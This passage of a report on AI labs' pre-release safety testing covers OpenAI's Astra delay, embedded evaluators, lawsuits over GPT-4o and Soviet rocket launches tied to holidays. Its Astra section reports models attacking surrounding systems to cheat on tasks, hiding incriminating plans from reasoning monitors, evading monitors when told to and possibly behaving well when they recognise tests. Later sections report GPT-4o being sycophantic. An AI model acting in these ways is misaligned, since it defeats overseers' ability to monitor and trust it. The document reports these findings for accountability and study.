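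The case for the clause is that holding back achieves less once an equally dangerous system is available elsewhere. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, saw the clause as a sign that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The last condition limits that race to some extent. If every company had the same clause, none could use it to make its safeguards weaker than the others', and a developer without such a rule would have to weaken its safeguards first. The others could then lower theirs to almost the same level, so in practice the least careful developer would set the standard.

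Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the revision withdrew the company's promise to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

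OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has released a dangerous system, and OpenAI must announce that it is using the clause. Anthropic's reasoning doesn't require such a release, because it rests on a prediction that others would keep going. That prediction may be right, but any company in a race can make it at any time, so Anthropic's reasoning is a weaker safeguard against excuses.

Neither change sets the number of days for testing, but both matter for the testing window because testers can appeal to a rule that can make their company wait. An employee who asks for three more weeks has a stronger case if the company has promised to stop when it lacks adequate protections than if it has said that stopping unilaterally might make things worse.

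The written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic did not fully predict what the companies did later. By September 2026, both had said that they had slowed a stage of training to improve safety, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026).

### Launches that waited

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight model in years, which anyone would be able to download, change and run on their own computers. In June Altman wrote on X that the model would not arrive that month because his researchers had made an unexpected advance and needed more time. In July, about a week before the new date, he postponed it again to run more safety tests and said he did not know how long they would take. OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August, 25 days after the second postponement.

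Only the second delay was for safety, and Altman gave a good reason for it: a company cannot take back an open-weight model after release. In this respect, gpt-oss was more like a missile than like ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported that it had fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and that even this version stayed below its "High" threshold. OpenAI therefore did the slow kind of test when it could not rely on fixing the product later.

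GPT-6 Astra is the better documented case because OpenAI published four statements about it in four weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which did not involve Astra, OpenAI stopped many internal uses of its models and paused part of the training of its newest ones for two weeks. The pause had already delayed Astra when tests in early August showed a large jump in its hacking ability.

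On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with a pause in all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

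OpenAI itself decided to delay the release. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan. The framework required safeguards for a model at this level, but OpenAI had written it, ran the tests and would judge when the safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. Outsiders cannot work out the full length of the delay, because the company had not published an earlier launch date. In *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson said that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". The delay was due partly to the general pause after Hugging Face and partly to the extra time that OpenAI then took to make the launch safe. It is therefore impossible to say whether the test result alone would have moved the date, especially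 as having to explain a break-in gives a company more reason to wait than a worrying score does.

Much of the time went into security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes tighter isolation of the computers on which models run code, and new software that monitors the models' reasoning and actions. If the software raises its most serious kind of alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and said that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI restarted it on 28 August.

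The company also trained Astra to refuse more requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test copied the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, giving the models very hard tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

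These are OpenAI's own figures, and one of its later findings makes them harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A model that can hide its intentions could also behave well because it recognises a test. OpenAI found no sign that Astra broke security rules more often without being told to, but said it was still investigating.

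OpenAI therefore launched Astra with a known weakness in one of its main protections. At first, it let only a small group of testers, including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure, use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The fallback plan for GPT-4o had also worked by changing what the company released, but with Astra, OpenAI moved the release date as well.

Three days after the launch, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much longer. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as one of several AI leaders who wanted governments or rivals to help impose restraint. Pachocki's statement is more credible because it went against his employer's commercial interest. It also suggests that the August pause had not resolved the larger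 problem.

Delaying a launch also does not reduce the risks inside a company. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from 2026, argues against holding back a release unless the developer also delays further development and its own use of the model. Its example is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public for four months. If the company keeps using a model to build the next one, the public knows less about what AI can do while the work continues. This argument applies less to Astra than to a case where only the launch date moves, because OpenAI also paused some training.

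### Who can hold up a release now

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started on these terms. The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that it can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

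Evaluators who already work inside the company avoid much of the problem of the short testing window, because they do not have to wait for a near-final model. They can follow its training for months and examine the company's procedures as well as the model's answers. In Amodei's words, their job is to "verify adherence" to safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the models, but he did not include a right to stop a launch.

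Amodei compared outside testers to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for an authority that can give the bank orders, and Soviet military representatives had a formal right to reject products. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company socially. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

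METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under this arrangement, examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers that important evidence was missing. These terms were clearly better than those for GPT-5.6 Sol, under which OpenAI could have blocked such conclusions. But without the removed evidence, readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

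OpenAI made similar agreements in November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In its announcement, "Our first phase of embedded assessments", OpenAI says that each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. The company can remove confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication. The assessors cannot delay a release. If a launch is close, a delay of a few weeks could mean that the findings appear on launch day or later, as METR's earlier findings did.

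In September 2026, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord extends outside assessment to more of the industry. In December, Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

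These dates set when companies hire auditors but not how long an auditor must have with a model. The companies are also due to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards exist. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor can report an objection to a launch but has no legal power to stop the launch. A state law requiring audits could be harder for a company to abandon. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said on X that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat proposals for such laws in states including Massachusetts.

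The US government is the outsider that has shown it can delay a release. It had already asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6, and *Beware delaying public deployment* describes how it used export controls to hold up Claude Fable, another Anthropic model. In August 2026 officials were working on a process for evaluating models before release, but companies did not yet know how long a review would take. The government also wants speed, which limits what testers can expect from it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

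A minimum test period would work without anyone having to object. The company could launch no sooner than a fixed number of days after giving testers a near-final model, so a delay in building the model would postpone the launch instead of shortening the tests. The European code's 20-business-day provision comes closest to such a rule, but the code is voluntary and does not impose a fixed waiting period before every launch.

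If METR's 15 days ran up to the launch, a minimum of 20 business days would have delayed o3 by only one to two weeks, depending on how OpenAI counted the days. OpenAI withstood waits of about the proposed length for gpt-oss and Astra, each nearly four weeks.

A company could still get around the rule by delivering an early checkpoint to start the testing period and then changing the model. The rule would need to restart the period after any substantial change, and somebody would have to decide which changes qualify. Extra time also helps little if testers do not know what to measure. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for finding out whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and METR's experience with Claude Mythos 5 shows that even a well-known tester can run out of sufficiently hard tasks.

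A minimum testing period would also leave the final decision with the company. It would stop the company from using up the testers' time, but on the twenty-first business day the company could launch regardless of what the testers had found. A separate rule would be needed to extend the delay after a bad result, and companies currently write that rule themselves.

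## Sworn testimony and lawsuits over AI launches

Unlike reporters and outside testers, courts can make executives answer questions under oath and order a company to pay for harm that its product caused. Testimony is usually better evidence than an anonymous interview because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers question each witness. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, is weaker evidence because it sets out what the plaintiffs hope to prove, often before they have seen any of the company's records. The best-known claims about GPT-4o's launch are still at that stage.

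### Safety reviews in the Musk trial

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued the company and Altman in 2024 for turning a charity into a business. The case went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers beforehand that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's side still brought up safety reviews to argue that Altman had misled his colleagues and neglected the charity's mission.

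OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that reviewed new models before release. In a recorded deposition, which jurors watched on 6 May, Mira Murati said Altman had told her the legal department did not think a new model needed this review. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". She had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer.

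Murati testified under oath that Altman gave her false information about whether a model needed a safety review. Some accounts go further than her testimony, but the sworn evidence does not establish that the model went without a review. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, it was the New Yorker that identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. The claim that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review came from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, who asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit organisations, to assume it was true. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reports. Schizer, who charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour, was giving an opinion and had no knowledge of the release.

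Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she conceded the model did not pose a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

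Campbell's concession makes her more believable, since Musk's lawyers had called her and it did not help their case. Her point about precedent is also good, because people who skip a check without consequences find it easier to skip the next one. But the reports of her testimony do not explain why Microsoft went ahead, so the India release is not evidence of pressure from a rival. It does show a gap in OpenAI's procedure, because the board could review a model only if everyone able to release it waited for the result.

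The India release was one of the reasons OpenAI's directors fired Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified by video that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also said that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the launch, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so it matters that McCauley's testimony supports hers.

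Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reports that Helen Toner, a third former director, testified to a pattern of poor candour. Her most quoted remark, that the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", comes from a podcast interview that Fortune (2024) reported two years before the trial. She was not under oath in the interview, but McCauley and Zilis have since sworn to much the same thing. Directors who learn of a launch only afterwards cannot ask beforehand how long the tests lasted.

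Altman denied on the stand that he had tried to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Zico Kolter, of the board's safety committee, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, after all the launches in dispute. Murati had wanted Altman to stay in 2023 because she feared OpenAI would fall apart without him. She now runs a competing company, which gives her a possible motive to criticise him, but she described the same distrust that the former directors did.

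On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI won on the time limit, so neither the jury nor the judge had to decide whether Altman had misled Murati or the board. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the testimony about safety reviews.

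### The Raine family's account of the GPT-4o launch

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, later filed a revised version, the *First Amended Complaint*. Like Fortune's sources, it alleges that OpenAI timed GPT-4o's launch to come a day before Google's event. According to the complaint, Altman moved the launch to 13 May from later in the year, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week, and he "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time for red-teaming.

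The Raines make all their claims about events inside OpenAI "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for what plaintiffs believe but do not know firsthand. Their account of the test week relies on press reports, and they quote the Washington Post's source on the launch party, so their complaint is not independent evidence about that week.

The allegation that Altman himself overruled the staff goes further than the press reports, and the Raines name no source for it. Fortune's sources said Murati told the safety staff that the date could not change. Both accounts could be right if she was passing on his decision. Internal messages from May 2024 might show who made the decision, and the plaintiffs' lawyers can demand them as the case proceeds.

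The Raines also say that the launch "triggered" the resignations of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who left the next day. Leike did complain publicly about the company's priorities, but Sutskever's departure is poor evidence about the test week because he had complained about Altman's management before the board fired Altman in 2023.

The Raines also make an allegation about the Model Spec, a set of rules for ChatGPT's behaviour that OpenAI issued five days before the launch. It instructed the model to give users in distress space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". The Raines say the earlier rules required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the passage they reproduce covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm.

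They give two explanations for the change: that haste left OpenAI with contradictory rules, and that the company deliberately dropped the refusal so that users would keep talking. Only the first would be a fault of the schedule, since more weeks of testing would not have prevented a rule that the company wanted. The second fits better with their claim that OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025, nine months after the rush to launch GPT-4o.

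### A perfect score on single questions

The Raines' strongest technical argument uses OpenAI's own figures. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the company reported results from two kinds of test for whether a model avoids giving instructions for self-harm. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on the older kind, in which a tester asks a single harmful question, but 73.5 percent on the newer kind, which uses conversations with several rounds of questions and answers. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o before launch almost entirely with single questions, although people talk to it at length.

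If that inference is right, the main problem was the kind of test OpenAI used. It could have run the single-question test for six months and still recorded 100 percent. The right test would have taken very little time, since a tester could hold ten conversations in an afternoon. If GPT-4o failed 26.5 percent of such conversations and each result was independent, ten conversations would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure (1 − 0.735¹⁰).

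More time before the launch could still have helped at an earlier step, because someone has to suspect that long conversations are a problem before writing a test for them. Experts with a month to use GPT-4o might have noticed its answers getting worse. But OpenAI published the new result almost 15 months after the launch, and the launch date did not prevent it from writing the new test in the summer of 2024, when millions of people were already using the model. The delay suggests that the company did not prioritize the problem, which is a more serious criticism than rushing one week of testing.

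The week of catastrophic-risk testing that the Washington Post described also doesn't support this argument, because a longer round of those tests would not necessarily have included conversations about suicide. The nine days that Fortune reported are more relevant to the Raines' case.

The gap between the two scores may also overstate the effect of conversation length. If the newer conversations contained harder requests, as OpenAI's newer refusal tests do, part of the drop comes from that difficulty. A conversation of several rounds is also very different from Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT, which his parents say reached more than 650 messages a day. Someone would have had to construct very long conversations to test for that.

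### OpenAI's defence and the present state of the case

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post listing improvements it hoped to make, including easier access to emergency services. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its "top priority is making sure ChatGPT doesn’t make a hard moment worse". OpenAI also acknowledged in the post that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines treat this as an admission that OpenAI had hidden a known fault. It is unclear from the wording whether the company learned of the fault before or after GPT-4o's launch.

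OpenAI's main legal argument in the family suits is that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective design even if it tested the product carefully. If ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence and show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care. Evidence of a rushed test week would then matter more.

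In a separate lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It has asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Other families have repeated the claim about GPT-4o's launch. Seven suits in November 2025 alleged that OpenAI knowingly released the model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic" (Fortune, 2025), meaning too ready to flatter and agree. If such warnings exist, they would be worse for OpenAI than the short test week, because someone would have found the fault before the launch and the company would have gone ahead anyway.

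The *Raine* case is now one of 33 coordinated lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. In August 2026 he approved a team of lawyers to lead them, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). At the start of December it was still undecided whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, and no trial date appears to have been set. Federal judge Richard Seeborg has refused to halt a similar wrongful-death suit while the state cases continue, the Daily Journal reports, so the two courts may answer the same questions differently.

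### The people and companies blamed

The Raines are suing three OpenAI companies, Altman, and up to ten employees and ten investors whom they cannot yet identify. American plaintiffs call such defendants "John Doe" and add the real names later. The unnamed employees are those who "participated in, directed, and/or authorized" the compressed testing. Read literally, that wording could include an engineer who worked through the week under protest as well as the executive who refused to extend it. The Raines accuse the investors of pushing for an early launch but offer no evidence that any of them did.

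Naming Altman as a defendant gives chief executives a personal reason to consider lawsuits before setting a launch date. That reason is weak so far, because companies commonly cover their executives' legal costs and, more than two and a half years after GPT-4o's launch, no court has ruled on whether OpenAI released it too soon. By contrast, a company that lets a rival launch first loses attention the same day. Still, the Raines can ask a court to rule on the release, whereas the Soviet inquiry into the R-16 explosion punished nobody.

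After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families sued OpenAI for failing to report the attacker's conversations to the police. New suits in September alleged that officials including Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had overridden the safety team's recommendation to report them. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The dispute is about monitoring after launch, not testing before it, but the families, like Google's reviewers of Bard, describe a company where safety staff could make recommendations but others made the decisions.

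Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived parents and the public by telling them ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The states cite whistleblowers to argue that the company has rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

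A deception claim is easier to prove in one respect, because the states can focus on what OpenAI promised and do not have to show that three more weeks of testing would have saved a particular person. But a company can avoid such a claim by promising less as well as by testing more.

In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the July break-in by OpenAI's models and later incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court order to halt further development. Such an order would bind all five companies, so none could object that it was stopping while the other four went on.

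### Penalties and payments

Two state laws also allow fines. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident, makes false statements about its risks, or breaks its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

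Neither law sets a minimum number of days for testing. A company that gave its testers one week and reported this honestly would break SB 53 only if its own framework had promised more, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. The fines are also small, since $1 million is roughly a millionth of OpenAI's value, which KTVU put at $852 billion in May 2026. The reporting duty may have more effect than the fine, because it bars covered companies from releasing a model without a safety document, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

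No AI developer is known to have paid damages or a fine for cutting a safety test short. The closest cases are settlements over other conduct. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which runs a chatbot app, agreed to settle several families' suits over harm to teenagers on undisclosed terms. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August over its social media services, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. If OpenAI also settled, the plaintiffs might receive money sooner, but no court would decide whether a week was long enough to test GPT-4o, and the company's records of that week could stay private.

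## Soviet rocket launches tied to anniversaries

Unlike OpenAI's records of GPT-4o's test week, many Soviet records of launch failures are now open after decades of secrecy, and several engineers and officers involved wrote memoirs or kept diaries. This material makes it possible to check how much political holidays drove the R-16 missile launch of 1960 and two space flights, Sputnik 2 in 1957 and Soyuz 1 in 1967.

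### Who wanted the R-16 before the holiday

In Chertok's account, the holiday date was Nedelin's own idea, and he brought the first launch forward from July 1961 to meet it. Other accounts agree about the holiday but divide the responsibility differently. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Yangel was equally responsible. He was eager to show Khrushchev what his design bureau could do, and in September 1960 he sent the first missile to the test range at Tyuratam, now called Baikonur, with many technical problems unsolved. Yoon (2004) writes in *Nedelin Disaster* that Yangel agreed to this reluctantly, under Nedelin's prodding. The accounts therefore differ on whether Nedelin, as the customer, overrode a reluctant designer or whether neither of the two most powerful men in the programme had a reason to wait.

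Khrushchev's role is harder to establish. He certainly wanted the missile, and there was a military reason to hurry apart from the holiday. The Soviet Union's only intercontinental missile, the R-7, used supercooled liquid oxygen, which made it slow to fuel and impractical as a weapon. Eyewitnesses said that on the day of the explosion Nedelin took at least two calls from the Kremlin, possibly from Khrushchev himself, asking when the R-16 would fly. But these accounts do not describe Khrushchev ordering a launch by 7 November, and Nedelin could have guessed that he would like one.

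An intelligence report (CIA, 1963) stated that the disaster happened "because the specialists were under pressure and tried to hurry." The report predates the published memoirs by decades, so the memoirists did not invent the time pressure afterwards. It does not confirm their claim that the launch was tied to a holiday.

On 3 October the State Commission set the launch for 23 October, fifteen days before the anniversary. The crew could therefore have launched up to two weeks late and still met Nedelin's date.

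### Two days on the launch pad

The missile had problems from the first day of tests at the range, mainly in its new flight control system. The crew finished those tests on 20 October, moved the missile to the pad the next morning and fuelled it on 23 October. Its propellants were poisonous and corrosive, and they ignited on contact with each other. Everyone without a task was supposed to leave before fuelling, but about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin and Yangel. Major General Konstantin Gerchik, who commanded the range, could not enforce the rule against his superior.

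According to RussianSpaceWeb, the crew then found a leak of 142 to 145 drops a minute. The technical managers judged it acceptable as long as it was contained and assigned soldiers from a chemical unit to watch it.

The next fault was more serious. Thin membranes kept the propellants in the tanks and out of the pipes to the engines. Technicians sent a command to burst a membrane in the second stage, but faults in the control panel caused the membranes on the first stage's fuel line to burst instead. With propellant in its pipes, the missile could stand on the pad for no more than two days. Minutes after the membranes burst, explosive charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off by themselves, and a device that distributed electric current failed.

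Because of the propellants' chemistry, the crew now had to launch by about 25 October, almost two weeks before the holiday, or drain the missile. Gerchik later said that his team had proposed draining it and taking it off the pad but was turned down. By some reports, Nedelin shouted that a nuclear war would leave no chance for such things.

Yoon writes that draining the missile would have taken at least several hours. RussianSpaceWeb's account suggests a much greater loss, because the crew had no procedure for draining it and the corrosive propellants would have left it unfit for another attempt. OpenAI could fall back on an earlier version of GPT-4o, but Nedelin's crew would have had to prepare another missile from the beginning and might well have missed 7 November. The holiday therefore gave the managers more to lose by choosing the safe option, though it did not force anyone to launch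 on 24 October. Had the target been July 1961, they could have discarded one missile and started again.

The managers instead postponed the launch by a day for repairs. Ogonyok, the Soviet magazine that broke the story in 1989, reported that workers had opened hatches and welded on the fully fuelled rocket. It called this "one of the gravest violations of safety precautions," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. RussianSpaceWeb mentions only that workers replaced the valves and the current distributor.

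On 24 October the State Commission waited at a viewing terrace 800 metres from the pad. When the crew announced another 30-minute delay, Nedelin went to the pad to find out what was going on, and his subordinates followed. He sat on a chair 15 to 20 metres from the missile. His closest associates later defended this as dedication, but other veterans said he had only distracted the crew.

By then the technicians were running several tests and launch preparations at once, and they overlooked a switch that turned on the missile's systems in sequence. It was still in its post-launch position after earlier tests. Before anyone in the command bunker noticed, the crew had switched on both stages' batteries and burst the second stage's membranes, leaving only one valve to keep the propellants out of the second-stage engine.

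Khrushchev's son Sergei quotes a witness who heard someone in the bunker ask whether to move the switch back to zero, and someone else answer, "Go ahead." The switch opened the valve on its way to zero.

The engine lit at 18:45, half an hour before the planned launch, with about 250 people around the missile. Its flame burned through the first-stage fuel tank below, and the explosion produced a fireball up to 120 metres across. Yangel survived because General Aleksandr Mrykin had invited him away for a cigarette. According to Chertok, two colleagues who went with them had hoped to persuade Yangel to delay the launch again.

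### The number of dead

The range's official list, dated 28 October 1960, lists 74 people killed on the pad and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, and searchers found two more bodies outside the launch site, bringing the total to 92. NOVA's *Mishaps of the Space Age* (2000) gives at least 91. The Space Review, an online magazine about spaceflight, gives 60 to 150, and Yoon reports estimates of up to 200.

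Yoon's own best estimate is about 122 deaths, comprising the same 74 people and another 48 who died of their injuries. The official list has 49 injured, so only one of them would have survived. Either the list missed many of the injured or the estimate is too high. *Disaster at the Cosmodrome* (Oberg, 1990) gives some independent evidence for the lower figure. Oberg counted 54 names at the mass grave, and his guide thought that about 40 other bodies had been sent home for burial, which would make 94.

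### No trial, and an invented air crash

Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev and a group of senior officials to investigate. They found that a flaw in the control system had allowed the valve to open during launch preparations, and that none of the earlier tests had revealed it. They also found that the fire would not have happened if the crew had reset the switch before turning on the batteries. They concluded that the test managers had been too confident in the missile and had made decisions without thorough analysis.

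With more time, a longer series of tests might have exposed the flaw, and a crew doing one job at a time would have been more likely to notice the switch. But the holiday and the calls from Moscow don't appear in the findings that RussianSpaceWeb reproduces.

The investigators asked for more tests of the control system and a review of the order of launch preparations. They also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and flights to resume in November. The next R-16 flew in February 1961. Yoon writes that it crashed, while the encyclopedia article *Nedelin catastrophe* counts the flight as a success. Even after the explosion, the missile was flying five months before July 1961, the date Chertok gives for its first planned launch. Either the July date was very generous, or the hurry continued after the holiday, which the military need for the missile would explain.

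Brezhnev told the staff at the range that the commission would not punish anybody, reportedly saying, "All guilty had been punished already." *Nedelin catastrophe* also repeats a conflicting claim that I. A. Doroshenko was held accountable. That claim is doubtful, because Smithsonian magazine describes an investigation that assigned no official blame and RussianSpaceWeb mentions no such case.

Brezhnev's promise may have helped the investigation, because engineers who fear prison have a reason to hide what they know. The promise was also convenient for the investigators. One of them, Konstantin Rudnev, headed the state committee for defence technology, and his deputy had sat on the R-16's State Commission. Blaming the dead protected the surviving officials who had wanted the missile quickly.

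Officials advised the families of the other victims to say their relatives had died in an air crash, as the government had said of Nedelin. The secrecy also caused immediate harm, because officials refused to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients until the doctors had asked several times.

An Italian news agency reported as early as 8 December 1960 that a rocket explosion had killed Nedelin and 100 others, but outsiders could not work out what had exploded. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, described a nuclear-powered missile. Oberg, who spent more than 25 years on the puzzle, argued in a 1981 book that it was a rocket bound for Mars. He mistakenly attributed the haste to the need to launch before the planets moved out of position.

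Soviet rocket engineers knew about the R-16 explosion, and some of them drew lessons from it. In December 1966, six years after the disaster, engineers again argued about what to do with dangerous propellant, this time in an uncrewed Soyuz spacecraft on the pad. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Arkady Ostashev, whose brother had died in the explosion, proposed draining some of it. Boris Dorofeev, another senior engineer, and Anatoly Kirillov, who led the launch team, wanted to leave it in to save time.

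Baikonur did adopt one firm rule. After another fatal missile accident on 24 October 1963, the range stopped launching rockets on that date.

### Sputnik 2

One successful holiday launch under Khrushchev was a satellite planned for the fortieth anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November 1957. He and Korolev began discussing it within days of the launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, which reached orbit on 4 October. Korolev had moved the Sputnik 1 launch forward by two days because he feared that the Americans would go first, so competition could also determine a Soviet launch date.

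Witnesses disagree about whether Khrushchev pressed Korolev to launch a satellite for the holiday. According to Chertok's account, as related by RussianSpaceWeb, Khrushchev telephoned leading rocket officials and "hinted" that he needed one. Korolev protested that rushing it could end in disaster, but Khrushchev insisted. Ostashev recalled that Korolev had promised to think about it. Sergei Khrushchev denied that his father had ever pressed designers to launch anything for a holiday, and thought he had only asked whether it was possible. Coming from the head of the ruling party, such a question was not very different from an order. Chertok was Korolev's deputy and Sergei was Khrushchev's son, so both had someone to protect.

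The government issued its formal order on 12 October, and Sputnik 2 flew 22 days later, on 3 November. RussianSpaceWeb's *Preparing Sputnik-2 for flight* quotes Chertok's recollection that the engineers built it "without preliminary design, or any kind of design." Workers made most parts from sketches, with the engineers beside them in the workshop, and only three elements had proper blueprints. The team built a mock-up and the flight version at the same time, so it could not use the mock-up to correct the flight version before starting work on it. The team did test the satellite in a vacuum chamber.

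Sputnik 2 carried a dog, Laika, and the engineers had no way to bring her back. The batteries could last five to seven days, but the temperature control system did not work properly, and Laika died of overheating within hours. Smithsonian magazine's *Laika Declassified* reports that a Russian institute revealed this only in 2002.

Haste is a likely cause of the overheating, though nobody has shown that another month would have prevented it. Soviet leaders considered the flight a triumph because the satellite reached orbit four days before the holiday and outsiders could not see what had gone wrong in the cabin. The people who had taken the risk therefore had little reason to think that a holiday launch at a few weeks' notice was a bad idea.

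### The decision to fly Soyuz 1

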